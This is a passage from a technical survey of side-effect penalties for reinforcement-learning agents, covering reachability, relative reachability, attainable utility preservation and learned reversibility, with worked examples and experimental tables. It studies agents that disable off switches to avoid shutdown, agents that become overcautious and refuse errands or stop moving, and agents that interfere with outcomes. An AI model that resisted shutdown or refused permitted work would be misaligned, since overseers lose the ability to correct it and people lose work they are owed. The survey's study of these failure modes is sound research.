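Encoders also differ in how strongly they react to changes in appearance, and a designer can't judge this from an encoder's general reputation. *The Right Future for Action* (2026) redrew the same simulated scene with different lighting and background textures, and applied five kinds of image damage, such as blur. States learned with the help of V-JEPA2, an encoder trained on video, moved least under all seven disturbances, while those learned from DINOv2 moved much further, especially when the texture changed. Yet in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), DINOv2 was the steadiest of three encoders. Agents built on it succeeded in 72% of attempts at the first level of changed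 appearance, compared with 47% for I-JEPA and 35% for MAE.

Distances between encoder outputs do not always work better than distances between pixels. *Video Replanning via Latent Embedding Refinement and Rejection-Based Sampling* (2025) compared DINO distance with pixel distance on two robot tasks with randomly altered backgrounds. DINO distance did better at opening a box, but pixel distance did better at sliding a brick, perhaps because DINO discards fine spatial detail. Masking out the background was a simple way to make the distance more robust. Changing the distance formula may help less. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) replaced one standard distance between outputs with another, and the agent could not plan any further ahead. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* reports that neither I-JEPA nor DINOv2 consistently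 ordered positions by how far a ball had to travel to its goal, though both were often informative near the goal.

Small but important changes are the hardest test. *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the medicine label example, in which photographs of 21 clean gemstones were edited to add dark deposits inside the stones, with everything else left the same. The experiment measured how much the edit lowered a classifier's confidence that the stone was clean, relative to the other grades. With MAE features, the average drop was 0.02 with a standard deviation of 1.16, so the response was erratic and close to zero on average. *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that encoders like CLIP can struggle with fine spatial detail and object attributes.

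A language model that describes the difference between two images might do better, but *STATUS Bench* (2025) found that such models handled an object's position more easily than its functional state. If that carries over to household damage, they would detect a moved vase more reliably than a cracked one. All these experiments come from planning and image recognition, so they show what changes the measurements but not how an agent would behave under a penalty based on them.

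### Comparing actions instead of states

The penalty in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* measures the distance between the action probabilities of the working agent and those of a "safe" agent, rather than between states. The safe agent's only reward is for avoiding side effects on the SafeLife boards. SARL uses two distances, one of which, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is symmetric and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69.

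The safe agent transfers between tasks. After learning on still boards where the task was to create patterns, it could, without further training, guide an agent that removed cells on boards with spawners. On those removal boards, an agent with an ordinary side-effect penalty caused little damage but failed at its task because it did very little. All the SARL agents did better at the task. On the other boards the methods performed about equally, though the ordinary penalty caused slightly less damage on still removal boards. The researchers kept the version of each agent that did best on the test boards, which probably makes all the results look somewhat better than they should.

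SARL moves the problem of the state distance to the training of the safe agent. That agent learns from SafeLife's own measure of side effects, so with a bad measure it would learn to avoid the wrong things. The distance between actions may also not reflect what an action does. If the safe agent would certainly stand still and the working agent would certainly push, the Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.69 whether the push moves a sofa or breaks a vase.

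### The seven cases by description

The table uses three of the hand-made descriptions. The coarse questions are which room each piece of furniture is in, how many kilograms of food there are, how many medicine bottles there are, and how many whole vases there are, to the nearest ten. There are 104 whole vases at the start. The whitelist permits only the change from eggs to omelette. For the energy score, the sofa slides along its length under the rule for objects the agent can pick up, and the curtains count as an object that opens.

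| Change | Does a coarse answer change? | Whitelist penalty | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtains opened | No | 0 | 1 |
| Sofa moved a metre | No | 0 | 0.08 |
| Eggs broken for an ordered omelette | No | 0 | 3 |
| One vase broken | No | 1 | 1 |
| A hundred vases broken | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Sofa moved a metre, blocking the fire exit | No | 0 | 0.08 |
| One digit changed on a medicine label | No | 0 | 0 |

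The whitelist gives the right result in the first five cases, and because the sofa adds no penalty, any λ above 1 makes the delivery robot take care. However, the result for the omelette depends on a single entry. A robot that also lights candles, opens letters and peels potatoes may need an entry for each, and until it has one, a peeled potato is penalized as much as a broken vase. With the coarse questions, harmless changes go unpenalized, but so does breaking a single vase. Under the energy score, the three eggs count as worse than the vase, and the curtains as equal to it.

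All three fail on the fire exit and the label. A designer could add the width of the clear path to each exit as a feature, and the sofa would then count heavily if it narrowed a path and hardly at all if it didn't. The label is harder to handle, because a feature that counts changed characters would give the new digit no more weight than a changed digit on a shopping list.

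## Distances based on whether a change can be undone

A robot that has pushed a sofa aside can push it back, but it can't turn shards back into a vase. Pixel counts don't capture this difference, and a list of features captures it only if the designer adds it. A distance can instead use *reachability*, or how reliably and quickly the agent can get from one state to another. Reachability depends on how the world works, so the designer doesn't need to list fragile objects.

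### Reachability and unreachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over all policies of E[γᴺ]

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and E is the average over chance. The discount factor γ is separate from the one for rewards. R is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. The *unreachability* of the baseline b from the present state s is then

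d(s, b) = 1 − R(s; b)

This is the cruder distance that caused no interference in the sushi restaurant, where the agent could never return to the start.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot needs 20 steps to put the sofa back after moving it. R is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82, so the moved sofa counts as 0.18. One broken vase counts as 1, and so do a hundred, because no number of steps will restore them.

In the delivery example, where the designer subtracts one penalty at the end, careful delivery now totals 9 − 0.18λ and careless delivery totals 10 − λ. The robot delivers carefully at any λ between about 1.2 and 49. This range doesn't change if the careless route also moves the sofa, because the broken vase already puts the distance at its maximum. With the pixel distance, no λ made the robot deliver carefully in either case.

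The value of γ determines how slow a repair can be before it counts as impossible. If putting a heavy sofa back takes 500 steps, moving it counts as 0.99 when γ is 0.99, almost the same as breaking the vase, but only 0.39 when γ is 0.999. When γ is 1, R becomes the best possible probability of ever reaching the baseline, and anything the agent can certainly undo counts as 0. If the robot can order an identical vase, breaking the old one then adds no penalty, even if the robot never places the order. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Krakovna recommends discounting for vases that the agent could mend. With γ at 0.99, breaking a vase that takes 200 steps to mend counts as 0.87.

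### A robot that can push but not pull

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a warehouse worker has to push boxes onto marked squares. The worker can't pull them, so many moves are irreversible and one mistake can make a level unsolvable, as *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains.

Suppose the delivery robot has no gripper either, and it pushes the sofa flat against a wall. It can't get behind the sofa to push it back out, so it can't return to the baseline and the distance is 1. Careful delivery totals 9 − λ and careless delivery 10 − λ. The robot breaks the vase at any λ below 10 and does nothing above that, as it did when distance was measured in pixels. Yet the sofa is undamaged, and its owner could pull it out in seconds. A designer could measure what the household can undo instead of what the robot can, but the agent would then need a good model of what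 people can do.

Some Sokoban pushes that look irreversible can be undone. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) shows a layout where a worker can get a box away from a wall by pushing it sideways, walking around it and pushing it back down. Returning to the start takes at least 17 moves, so at γ = 0.99 the original push has an irreversibility score of 1 − 0.99^17 ≈ 0.16.

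The other fault of unreachability is that once the baseline is out of reach, further damage does not increase the penalty. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, calls this the "what the hell effect", in which an agent that has taken one irreversible action has no reason to avoid others. For example, an agent that has to break an egg to make an omelette can then set the kitchen on fire at no extra penalty.

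With the stepwise baseline, unreachability does add up when the robot breaks vases one at a time, because each break makes the previous state unreachable. But a push that topples one vase still counts the same as one that topples a whole shelf of them.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* to fix this. It looks at every possible state x, not only the baseline, and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

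d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. A state that has become easier to reach adds nothing to the sum.

A room with n vases shows how this works. Let each vase be either whole or broken, let the robot be able to break any of them, and set γ to 1. There are 2ⁿ states, and with every vase whole the robot can reach them all. After it has broken k vases it can reach only the 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ states in which those k are broken. The share it has lost is

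1 − 2⁻ᵏ

| Vases broken | Relative reachability | Added by the last vase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 1 − 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |

Krakovna and colleagues give an example of a room with two vases, where breaking one also gives a distance of 0.5. They then compare a state in which only the first vase is broken with a baseline in which only the second is. The robot can reach two states from either, but relative reachability still gives a distance of 1/4, because one of the four possible states can be reached from the baseline but not from the current state. *Empowerment*, an older measure of how much control an agent has over its surroundings, can miss a swap like this.

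Each further broken vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. If sparing a vase reduces the reward by 1, a robot that meets a single vase spares it when λ is above 2. When ten vases stand in the way, breaking them all gains 10 and adds only 0.999λ to the penalty, so the same robot breaks all ten even at a λ between 2 and 10. With a hundred vases, λ has to be above 100 to prevent this. The distance no longer jumps straight to its maximum, but after a few vases the effect is much the same. A designer could instead use minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of states that the robot can still reach. That share is 2⁻ᵏ after k broken vases, so the distance would be k and every vase would count as 1.

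Relative reachability is never larger than unreachability. To reach a state x from s, the agent can always go back to b first and continue from there, so R(s; x) is at least R(s; b) times R(b; x). The loss for any one state therefore can't exceed 1 − R(s; b), and neither can the average. The penalty for the sofa that takes 20 steps to restore is at most 0.18, and it is 0 if γ is 1.

### The box experiment

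Krakovna and colleagues compared the two distances in a small grid world where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right. It can push the box back from there, but doing so leaves the agent on the wrong side of the box. The agent therefore can't return to the starting state on either route.

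The agent earned 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. It learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table estimating the future reward of every action in every state. The share of random actions fell from 100% to zero over 9,000 episodes, and the agent then ran for 1,000 more episodes without random actions. As in the sushi experiment, the researchers kept the best of eight penalty weights, and they averaged the results over 20 runs with different random seeds. A score of 1 means the longer route, and 0 means the corner.

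| Penalty | Score with each of the three baselines |
|---|---|
| None | 0 (no baseline) |
| Unreachability | 0 |
| Relative reachability | Close to 1 |

Unreachability gave both routes the maximum penalty, so the agent took the shorter one however heavily the penalty was weighted. Relative reachability accounts for the fact that a box in the corner rules out every state with the box anywhere else. Attainable utility, which the next section covers, also scored close to 1.

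This is good evidence that the distance caused the failure, rather than the baseline or λ. It is weaker evidence about overcaution, because the test doesn't include a large loss of positions that nobody would mind. The agent had to move the box on either route, and the researchers counted only the corner as harm, so the test shows that relative reachability can rank two irreversible pushes when lost box positions are the harm.

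Another version of the penalty takes the absolute value of each difference, so that gains in reachability count as well as losses. In one test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With the inaction baseline, the agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, presumably because an agent that stays on can reach more states than one that is off. The agent penalized for both gains and losses left the switch alone. But penalizing gains makes the agent more cautious in general, since it would be penalized for opening a jammed cupboard for its owner as well as for jamming one.

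### All states count equally

The push-only robot shows the effect of penalizing lost positions that nobody cares about. Suppose the sofa fills one cell of a ten-by-ten grid. From the middle of the room, the robot can push it to all 100 cells. Once the sofa is against a wall, the robot can only slide it along that wall, which leaves 10 cells. The sofa then counts as 0.9 and a broken vase as 0.5. If both deliveries push the sofa to the wall, careful delivery totals 9 − 0.9λ and careless delivery 10 − 0.95λ. Careful delivery beats careless delivery only when λ is above 20, and it beats doing nothing only when λ is below 10, so no λ makes the robot deliver carefully. It breaks the vase at any λ below about 10.5 and does nothing above that, this time because pushing the sofa to the wall rules out so many positions.

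The value of 0.5 for breaking the vase also depends on how the states are described. If the vase could stand whole in any of 50 places, breaking it would leave only one of 51 states reachable, and the break would count as 0.98.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight, since people value some states much more than others. If the states with the sofa away from that wall carry only 1% of the total weight, pushing it there counts as 0.01. But someone has to know beforehand that the sofa's place doesn't matter. Krakovna accepts this on AXRP, where she agrees with the researcher Rohin Shah that a useful measure of impact probably can't be neutral about human values. She mentions Stuart Armstrong's example of an agent knocking a bucket of water into a swimming pool. The spill is equally irreversible whether the bucket held ordinary water or something special, and the two cases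 differ only in how much people care about what was in the bucket. She thinks a separate penalty for side effects might have one advantage over learning all of people's values directly, because it could be easier to inspect.

### Irreversible acts that people want

The usual reply to the omelette problem is that the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs. This also works for unreachability, but once the agent has broken the eggs, it can break anything else without further penalty. Relative reachability works better when the omelette needs few eggs. Breaking three eggs gives a distance of 0.875, and breaking a vase on the way to the stove adds 0.0625. If sparing the vase reduces the reward by 1, the agent spares it when the penalty weight λ is above 16, and an omelette with a reward of 50 is still worth making up to a λ of 56.

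With fifteen eggs, the same vase adds only about 0.000015. Protecting it would take a λ above 65,000, and with a λ that high the agent would never cook. So an agent whose job legitimately requires many irreversible changes, such as a cook or a demolition robot, will either refuse the work or ignore the damage around it.

Reachability also does not account for negative rewards the agent would receive on the way to a state. Krakovna and colleagues note that a state one step away counts as easy to reach even when that step brings a large negative reward. They suggest adding a term for these rewards.

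### Worlds in which states rarely recur

Suppose 20 lamps in the room flicker on and off at random, so the exact pattern of the baseline comes up about once in a million steps. At γ = 0.99, unreachability is then about 0.9999 even if the robot has touched nothing, and 1 if it has broken the vase. The lamps are less of a problem for relative reachability, because they shrink every difference by roughly the same factor and a larger λ compensates. But a real room also has dust, draughts and people, so the agent will hardly ever see the same state twice and has little experience from which to estimate R.

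For large worlds, Krakovna and colleagues offer a variant in which the agent only has to get close to a state. It scores e^(−δ) for a state at distance δ from its target, where δ is a second distance that the designer chooses. This brings back the original problem of treating a moved sofa as a bigger change than a broken vase. If δ is the number of changed pixels divided by 1,000 and γ is 1, then after a vase breaks, the agent can still score 0.67 for the states where it was whole, a loss of 0.33. If a sofa gets stuck 20,000 pixels from its old position, the agent can score practically zero for the states where it was there, a loss of 1.

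Chance also complicates the baseline. If a visitor comes in and eats the sandwich on the table one day in ten, the agent should not interfere on that day and should not destroy the sandwich on the other nine. On AXRP, Krakovna says this requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened that same day, not with an average over all days. A designer can do this in a simulation by fixing the random numbers, but Krakovna doesn't know how to do it outside one.

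### The cost of checking every pair

The exact calculation requires the reachability of every state from every other. A grid of 100 cells with one sofa, one box and one robot has about 970,000 states, and so nearly a trillion pairs. Krakovna adds that an agent doesn't know all the states when it starts training. She proposes checking a set of representative states instead.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the agent an extra reward for how well it could still reach randomly chosen goal states after finishing its task, but never for doing better than an agent that had done nothing. If the do-nothing agent needs n′ steps to reach a goal and the real one needs n, the extra reward for that goal is min(γⁿ, γⁿ′). Relative reachability instead subtracts a penalty of γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′). The agent can't affect γⁿ′, so the two methods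 create the same incentives in a deterministic environment.

The researchers compared an exact version with a small neural network that estimates how reachable a goal state is from a start state. Besides the box world, they used Sokoban rooms in which the agent collects two or three coins and can save time by pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them. The coins vanish when collected, so the agent can never return to its starting state after collecting one. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode.

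| Extra reward | Vase in the way | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Exact future goals | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for returning to the start works only in the vase world, where the task requires nothing irreversible. The network prevents most of the damage but still causes about one side effect per episode in the largest room, which is tiny by practical standards. The table can't show overcaution that keeps the agent from doing its task, because the researchers chose the strongest weight at which the agent still earned its full reward, or 90% of it for the network.

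### Learning which way time runs

Grinsztajn and colleagues avoid computing reachability altogether. If an agent often sees a whole vase followed by shards and never the reverse, the break is probably irreversible. A network can learn this from the order of events, without labels from people:

1. The program picks two observations from the same run, no more than a set number of steps apart.
2. It shuffles them, and the network guesses which came first.
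3. If the network is confident that the state before an action always precedes the state after it, the program treats the action as irreversible.

One version of the method subtracts a penalty when an action looks too hard to reverse. The other blocks such actions and makes the agent choose again.

The side-effect test was a grid with a stone path and grass that turns brown permanently when the agent steps on it. An ordinary agent walked anywhere, while an agent with the penalty learned to keep to the path. For the blocking version, the researchers first trained the network on a randomly moving agent. In all ten runs, the new agent then reached its goal without spoiling any grass throughout training, though it learned more slowly. In Sokoban, the penalty helped an agent solve every level in a set of 1,000.

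These results are encouraging, but every irreversible change in the grass world is also unwanted, so an agent can't be overcautious about the grass. The network also learns only from what the agent does. If a robot always pushes the sofa to the left and never back, the network will classify the push as irreversible. To limit this problem, Grinsztajn and colleagues rely on agents that keep changing their behaviour and act partly at random. They prove that if the agent takes every action with probability at least ρ, an action it can undo in K steps gets a reversibility estimate of at least ρᴷ/2. For the 17-move return in Sokoban and a ρ of 0.05, that minimum is about 4 × 10⁻²³, which is too small to tell from zero.

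The threshold for counting a change as reversible also matters, because the agent can't learn its task if the threshold is too strict and can cause damage if it is too loose. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the use of one threshold for every situation. It also criticises the short window between the two observations, which misses cases where the agent takes a long time to return to an earlier state. It replaces the classifier with a running estimate from the agent's own experience and adds a way to roll back missteps. Outside a simulator, rollback can't repair a broken vase, so it helps only with changes that were already reversible.

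Other researchers use reversibility to keep robots learning when nobody resets the room between attempts. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a classifier to check whether the agent is in a state it can't leave, so that it can ask for an intervention. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) offers a scale of reversibility for measuring how agents cope without resets. Getting stuck interferes with a robot's training, but an irreversible side effect such as a shattered vase may not.

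### Learned distances in time

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define a *successor distance*. Pick a random future moment, with each step less likely than the one before by a factor γ, and let p(g | s) be the probability that an agent starting in s is in state g at that moment. The distance is

d(s, g) = min over all policies of log( p(g | g) / p(g | s) )

They prove that this is a quasimetric even when the world is partly random. An agent that gets from s to g in N steps is then in the same position as one that started in g, so p(g | s) equals E[γᴺ] times p(g | g). The successor distance is therefore −log R(s; g), the negative logarithm of reachability. The sofa that takes 20 steps to restore is at a distance of 0.20, and the broken vase is infinitely far from its baseline. An agent with an infinite penalty for broken eggs would not make an omelette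 for any reward, so a designer would have to cap the distance or convert it back into unreachability.

In practice, a network estimates the distance by learning from recorded runs to distinguish states that followed a given state from states picked at random. The estimate depends on what the recordings contain, so if they never show anyone closing the curtains, opening them may look as hard to undo as breaking a vase.

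Quasimetrics help with part of this problem. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) prove that if an agent chooses its actions by a quasimetric and always takes the best action towards nearby goals, whatever its starting point, it also takes the best action towards distant goals. The proof extends the range by repeated doubling. This could reduce the overcaution caused by a side-effect penalty, because a network that has seen only short pushes could infer that several in a row will return the sofa. But a chain of short returns can only show that a long return is possible, so the network would still need other evidence to learn that the shards will never become a vase.

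Both papers are about how well agents reach goals. Using their distances in a side-effect penalty is a plausible next step, but success at reaching goals is weak evidence of how a network rates changes that no agent can reverse, which is where the penalty most needs to be accurate.

### The seven cases by reversibility

The table assumes that the robot can pull as well as push, and that it needs 5 steps to close the curtains, 10 to correct the label and 20 to restore the sofa. The designer subtracts one penalty at the end. The omelette takes three eggs, and each egg or vase is either whole or broken.

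| Change | Unreachability, γ = 0.99 | Relative reachability, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Curtains opened | 0.05 | 0 |
| Sofa moved a metre | 0.18 | 0 |
| Eggs broken for an ordered omelette | 1 | 0.875 |
| One vase broken | 1 | 0.5 |
| A hundred vases broken | 1 | Just under 1 |
| Sofa moved a metre, blocking the fire exit | 0.18 | 0 |
| One digit changed on a medicine label | 0.10 | 0 |

The curtains and the sofa count for much less than the vase, and the designer didn't have to list either of them. The eggs count for at least as much as the vase, and a hundred vases count for at most twice as much as one.

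Under both distances, the blocked exit and the altered label count as harmless because the robot could easily undo them, although nothing requires it to. Simulating the future from both states helps with the label. In one of the two futures, the patient takes 70 milligrams and dies, which no robot can reverse. Unreachability is then 1, and relative reachability is 0.5 if the description records the patient only as alive or dead. These are the same values as for one broken vase. The sofa in front of the exit still counts as almost nothing unless the simulation includes a fire.

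## Distances based on what can still be achieved

Reachability depends on exact states, such as the room with the sofa back in its old place, but most goals don't require an exact state. A robot that has to put flowers in a vase can do so wherever the sofa stands, but not if the vase is broken. *Attainable utility* is how well an agent could do on a goal if it pursued that goal from the present state. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed a method, known as AUP, that chooses a set of goals other than the agent's task and penalizes changes in their attainable utility.

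Distances based on what can still be achieved rest on the assumption that the designer's reward may be wrong and that the designer will want to correct it later. The agent has not been told the correct goal. But breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so an agent that can still pursue many other goals can probably still pursue the correct one.

### A worked example with three goals

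Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted reward the agent could collect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued goal i as well as possible. With m goals, and ∅ for the no-op, the penalty for an action is

(1/m) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent never has to pursue these goals while it works. It only needs estimates of how well it would do.

Suppose the delivery robot has three other goals: putting flowers in the vase, reaching a charging socket, and reaching a bookshelf in the next room. Each gives a reward of 1 per step once the robot has achieved it. The attainable utility of a goal k steps away, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is γᵏ. Let γ be 0.99, and let the goals be 10, 20 and 30 steps away, respectively. Pushing the sofa lengthens the route to the socket by two steps and shortens the route to the bookshelf by two. Unlocking a connecting door brings the bookshelf within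 5 steps.

| Goal | After waiting | Sofa pushed | Vase broken | Door unlocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers in the vase | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0 | 0.904 |
| Charging socket | 0.818 | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Bookshelf | 0.740 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.951 |
| Average absolute change | | 0.010 | 0.301 | 0.070 |
| Average loss | | 0.005 | 0.301 | 0 |

The vase counts about 29 times as much as the sofa. If no other changes are penalized, the robot delivers by the careful route at any λ between about 3.5 and 860, whether both routes push the sofa or only the careful one does.

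Walking narrows this range because each step takes the robot nearer to some goals and further from others, changing each attainable utility by about 1% compared with waiting. Over a 40-step delivery, these changes add up to about 0.33, slightly more than the change from breaking the vase, and the upper limit on λ falls to about 26. A lower γ makes this worse, and Turner and colleagues found that it penalized movement heavily. In their box world, a γ of about 0.996 worked best. Results got worse closer to 1 because the agent needed more experience to learn the values.

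### Penalizing losses or all change

Krakovna and colleagues showed that attainable utility and relative reachability are both *value-difference measures*, with the general form

d(s, b) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Here x indexes the sources of value, Vₓ is the value available from a state, wₓ is a weight, and f turns each difference into a contribution to the distance. In relative reachability, each x is a state to reach and f(z) is max(z, 0), so only losses count. In attainable utility, each x is a goal and f(z) is |z|, so gains count as well. A designer can combine either f with either source of value.

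Both versions obey the triangle inequality, so an agent can't lower the penalty for a loss by splitting it into small steps. The absolute version is also symmetric, so mending a vase adds as much to the penalty as breaking one. In the example, unlocking the door adds nearly seven times as much to the penalty as pushing the sofa, although its only effect on the three goals is that the robot gets to the bookshelf sooner. If an errand worth 0.2 requires an unlocked door, the robot refuses it at any λ above 2.8. Protecting the vase takes a higher λ than that, so a robot that is penalized enough to protect the vase also refuses the errand. Counting only losses removes this overcaution.

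Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses. As with relative reachability, a penalty on losses alone doesn't stop an agent from avoiding shutdown, and the designer then can't correct the reward. The choice of f is therefore a trade-off, because penalizing only losses allows useful improvements but also lets the agent protect itself from correction.

Even a penalty that counts gains can understate the effect of disabling the off-switch if it compares outcomes only one step ahead. Suppose a single goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on. If the agent can still disable the switch on its next step, waiting now lowers the achievable return for that goal by only 1. With γ at 0.996, simulating both futures up to the shutdown raises the difference to about 250.

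### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested the penalty in five grid worlds. The agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a pacing person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. The agent had 30 goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. All the penalized agents in this table could simulate the future.

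| Agent | Crate | Person | Switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

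Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it would also pass all five tests with their baseline and absolute differences. The table is therefore good evidence about the baseline and f, but it doesn't show that goals work better than states.

They also divided the penalty by the total attainable utility after waiting, so that a given λ would have roughly the same effect in every world. But reaching the target ended the episode, after which the agent could achieve none of its other goals, so finishing the task counted as losing all attainable utility. The agent's net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, and it never finished when λ was above 1. In the delivery example, the scaled penalty would be 0.37 for breaking the vase and 1 for ending the episode.

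### One random goal on the SafeLife boards

A SafeLife board has billions of possible states, far too many to give each one its own random reward and learn the values. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* used a single goal, produced by an encoder:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps, and an encoder learns to compress each screen into one number.
2. That number becomes the reward for the other goal. Over a million steps, a network learns to estimate how well the agent could do on it after each action.
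3. The agent trains for 3.9 million steps on the game's reward minus λ times the absolute difference between acting and waiting. λ rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.1.

The researchers didn't tell the agents that green patterns mattered or choose a goal that would protect them. Three of the four tasks were versions of creating cells in blue areas, and the fourth was removing red cells. The researchers trained each agent on sets of eight boards and tested it on the same boards, so the results don't show how the agents would do on new ones. They scored damage to green patterns with SafeLife's earth-mover distance.

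Two comparison agents had no penalty. One used proximal policy optimization (PPO), as did the agents with a penalty, and the other used deep Q-learning, an older method. A third agent had an AUP penalty whose goal was a randomly weighted sum of the screen's pixels, with no trained encoder. The last agent lost reward for every cell that differed from the cell's starting value, which is essentially the cell count from the 2019 experiments. Including it allows a direct comparison between penalizing changes in attainable utility and penalizing the number of changed cells.

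| Task | AUP's reward, against PPO | AUP's damage, against PPO | Cell-count agent, against AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation, few green cells | Higher | 28% | Less reward, also little damage |
| Creation, more green cells | Lower | 63% | Less reward, less damage |
| Removal | About equal | About 75% | Less reward, much less damage |
| Creation with spawners | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

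The cell-count agent earned less reward than the AUP agent on every task. On the three still boards it did at least reasonably well on damage, because the number of changed cells closely tracks the damage score there, but it did less of its task. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* gives the example of crates, which an agent can push aside and put back. The AUP penalty for this was small, while the cell-count penalty constrained the agent more.

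With spawners, the cell-count agent wandered and usually earned nothing, while the AUP agent did better than PPO on both reward and damage and finished in 67% of the time. But this comparison changes the baseline as well as the distance, because the cell count used the starting state and AUP compared acting with waiting. The still boards are better evidence about the distance. AUP did more of the task on these boards, but it also did more damage on two of the three tasks. The researchers used only one weight for the cell-count penalty, the best from the 2019 experiments, but tuned the other settings on the easiest creation task.

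A proof in the paper shows why movable objects add little to the distance. If the agent can get with certainty from either of two states to the other within k steps, the value of any goal with rewards between 0 and 1 differs between them by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). Rescaled as in the example above, the limit is 1 − γᵏ. For a sofa that takes 20 steps to put back, this is 0.18 at γ = 0.99, the same value that unreachability gives. The limit applies to every goal, so a random goal can't make the robot very overcautious about a change it can quickly undo, but there is no such limit for a change it can't undo, such as breaking a vase.

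Other results are harder to explain. The random pixel sum reduced damage only slightly on the still boards but by 48% with spawners, where it also matched AUP's reward. Four or eight goals worked worse than one, although more goals had helped in the small grid worlds. Results also varied a lot between sets of boards. In a second experiment on the easiest task, AUP kept 98% of PPO's reward but still caused just over half as much damage as PPO, compared with 28% in the main test. The agent was also still sensitive to λ. At a final value of 0.5 it became more cautious, and above that it stopped moving entirely. In his summary of *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner says that scaling up took less engineering than he had expected, but that he remains somewhat pessimistic about using such penalties directly on artificial general intelligence.

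### Future tasks and the baseline filter

The future-task method has a similar motive. Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment.

On its own, a reward for still being able to do future tasks encourages the agent to interfere. For example, the agent takes a dish of sushi away from a customer, because no later task can involve the sushi once it is eaten. The same problem arises in a simple world that moves irreversibly from state A to state B unless the agent prevents it. The agent will prevent the change if the probability the designer assigns to a future task in A is more than 1 − γ times the probability of a task in B, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the agent allows the change only if the designer considers the task in B at least 100 times as likely as the task in A.

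Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a filter. They imagine a reference agent that has done nothing since the start, and send it and the real agent towards the same goal. The real agent collects the extra reward only when both have arrived. If the reference agent can't reach the goal because the customer has eaten the sushi, saving the sushi earns no extra reward. In a predictable world, no policy can earn more of this reward than doing nothing, because the real agent can't collect it before the reference agent arrives. In the sushi world, the filter reduced interference from once per episode to zero for the exact method, and from 0.64 to 0.05 for the neural network.

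The reference agent starts from the beginning of the episode so that the agent still has a reason to close a front door it has opened. The drawback is offsetting, where the agent may rescue a vase from the belt and then put it back. Krakovna and colleagues suggest addressing this by giving the task reward for every step on which the vase is whole, instead of once for lifting it off. This seems reasonable, since keeping the vase whole is the task, and designers find tasks easier to describe than side effects.

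The filter doesn't reduce overcaution about states that nobody wants, because all goal states still count equally, as they do in relative reachability.

### Distant effects, other people and the choice of goals

Attainable utility depends on how soon the agent could collect a reward, so distant damage changes it very little. If the robot leaves a tap running and floods a cellar 500 steps away, a goal that needs the cellar dry was worth only 0.007 before the flood at γ = 0.99. One step towards the charging socket changes the value of reaching the socket by 0.008. Raising γ to 0.999 would increase the cellar goal's value to 0.61, but the agent would need far more experience to learn such long-range values. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* lists distant effects as an open problem.

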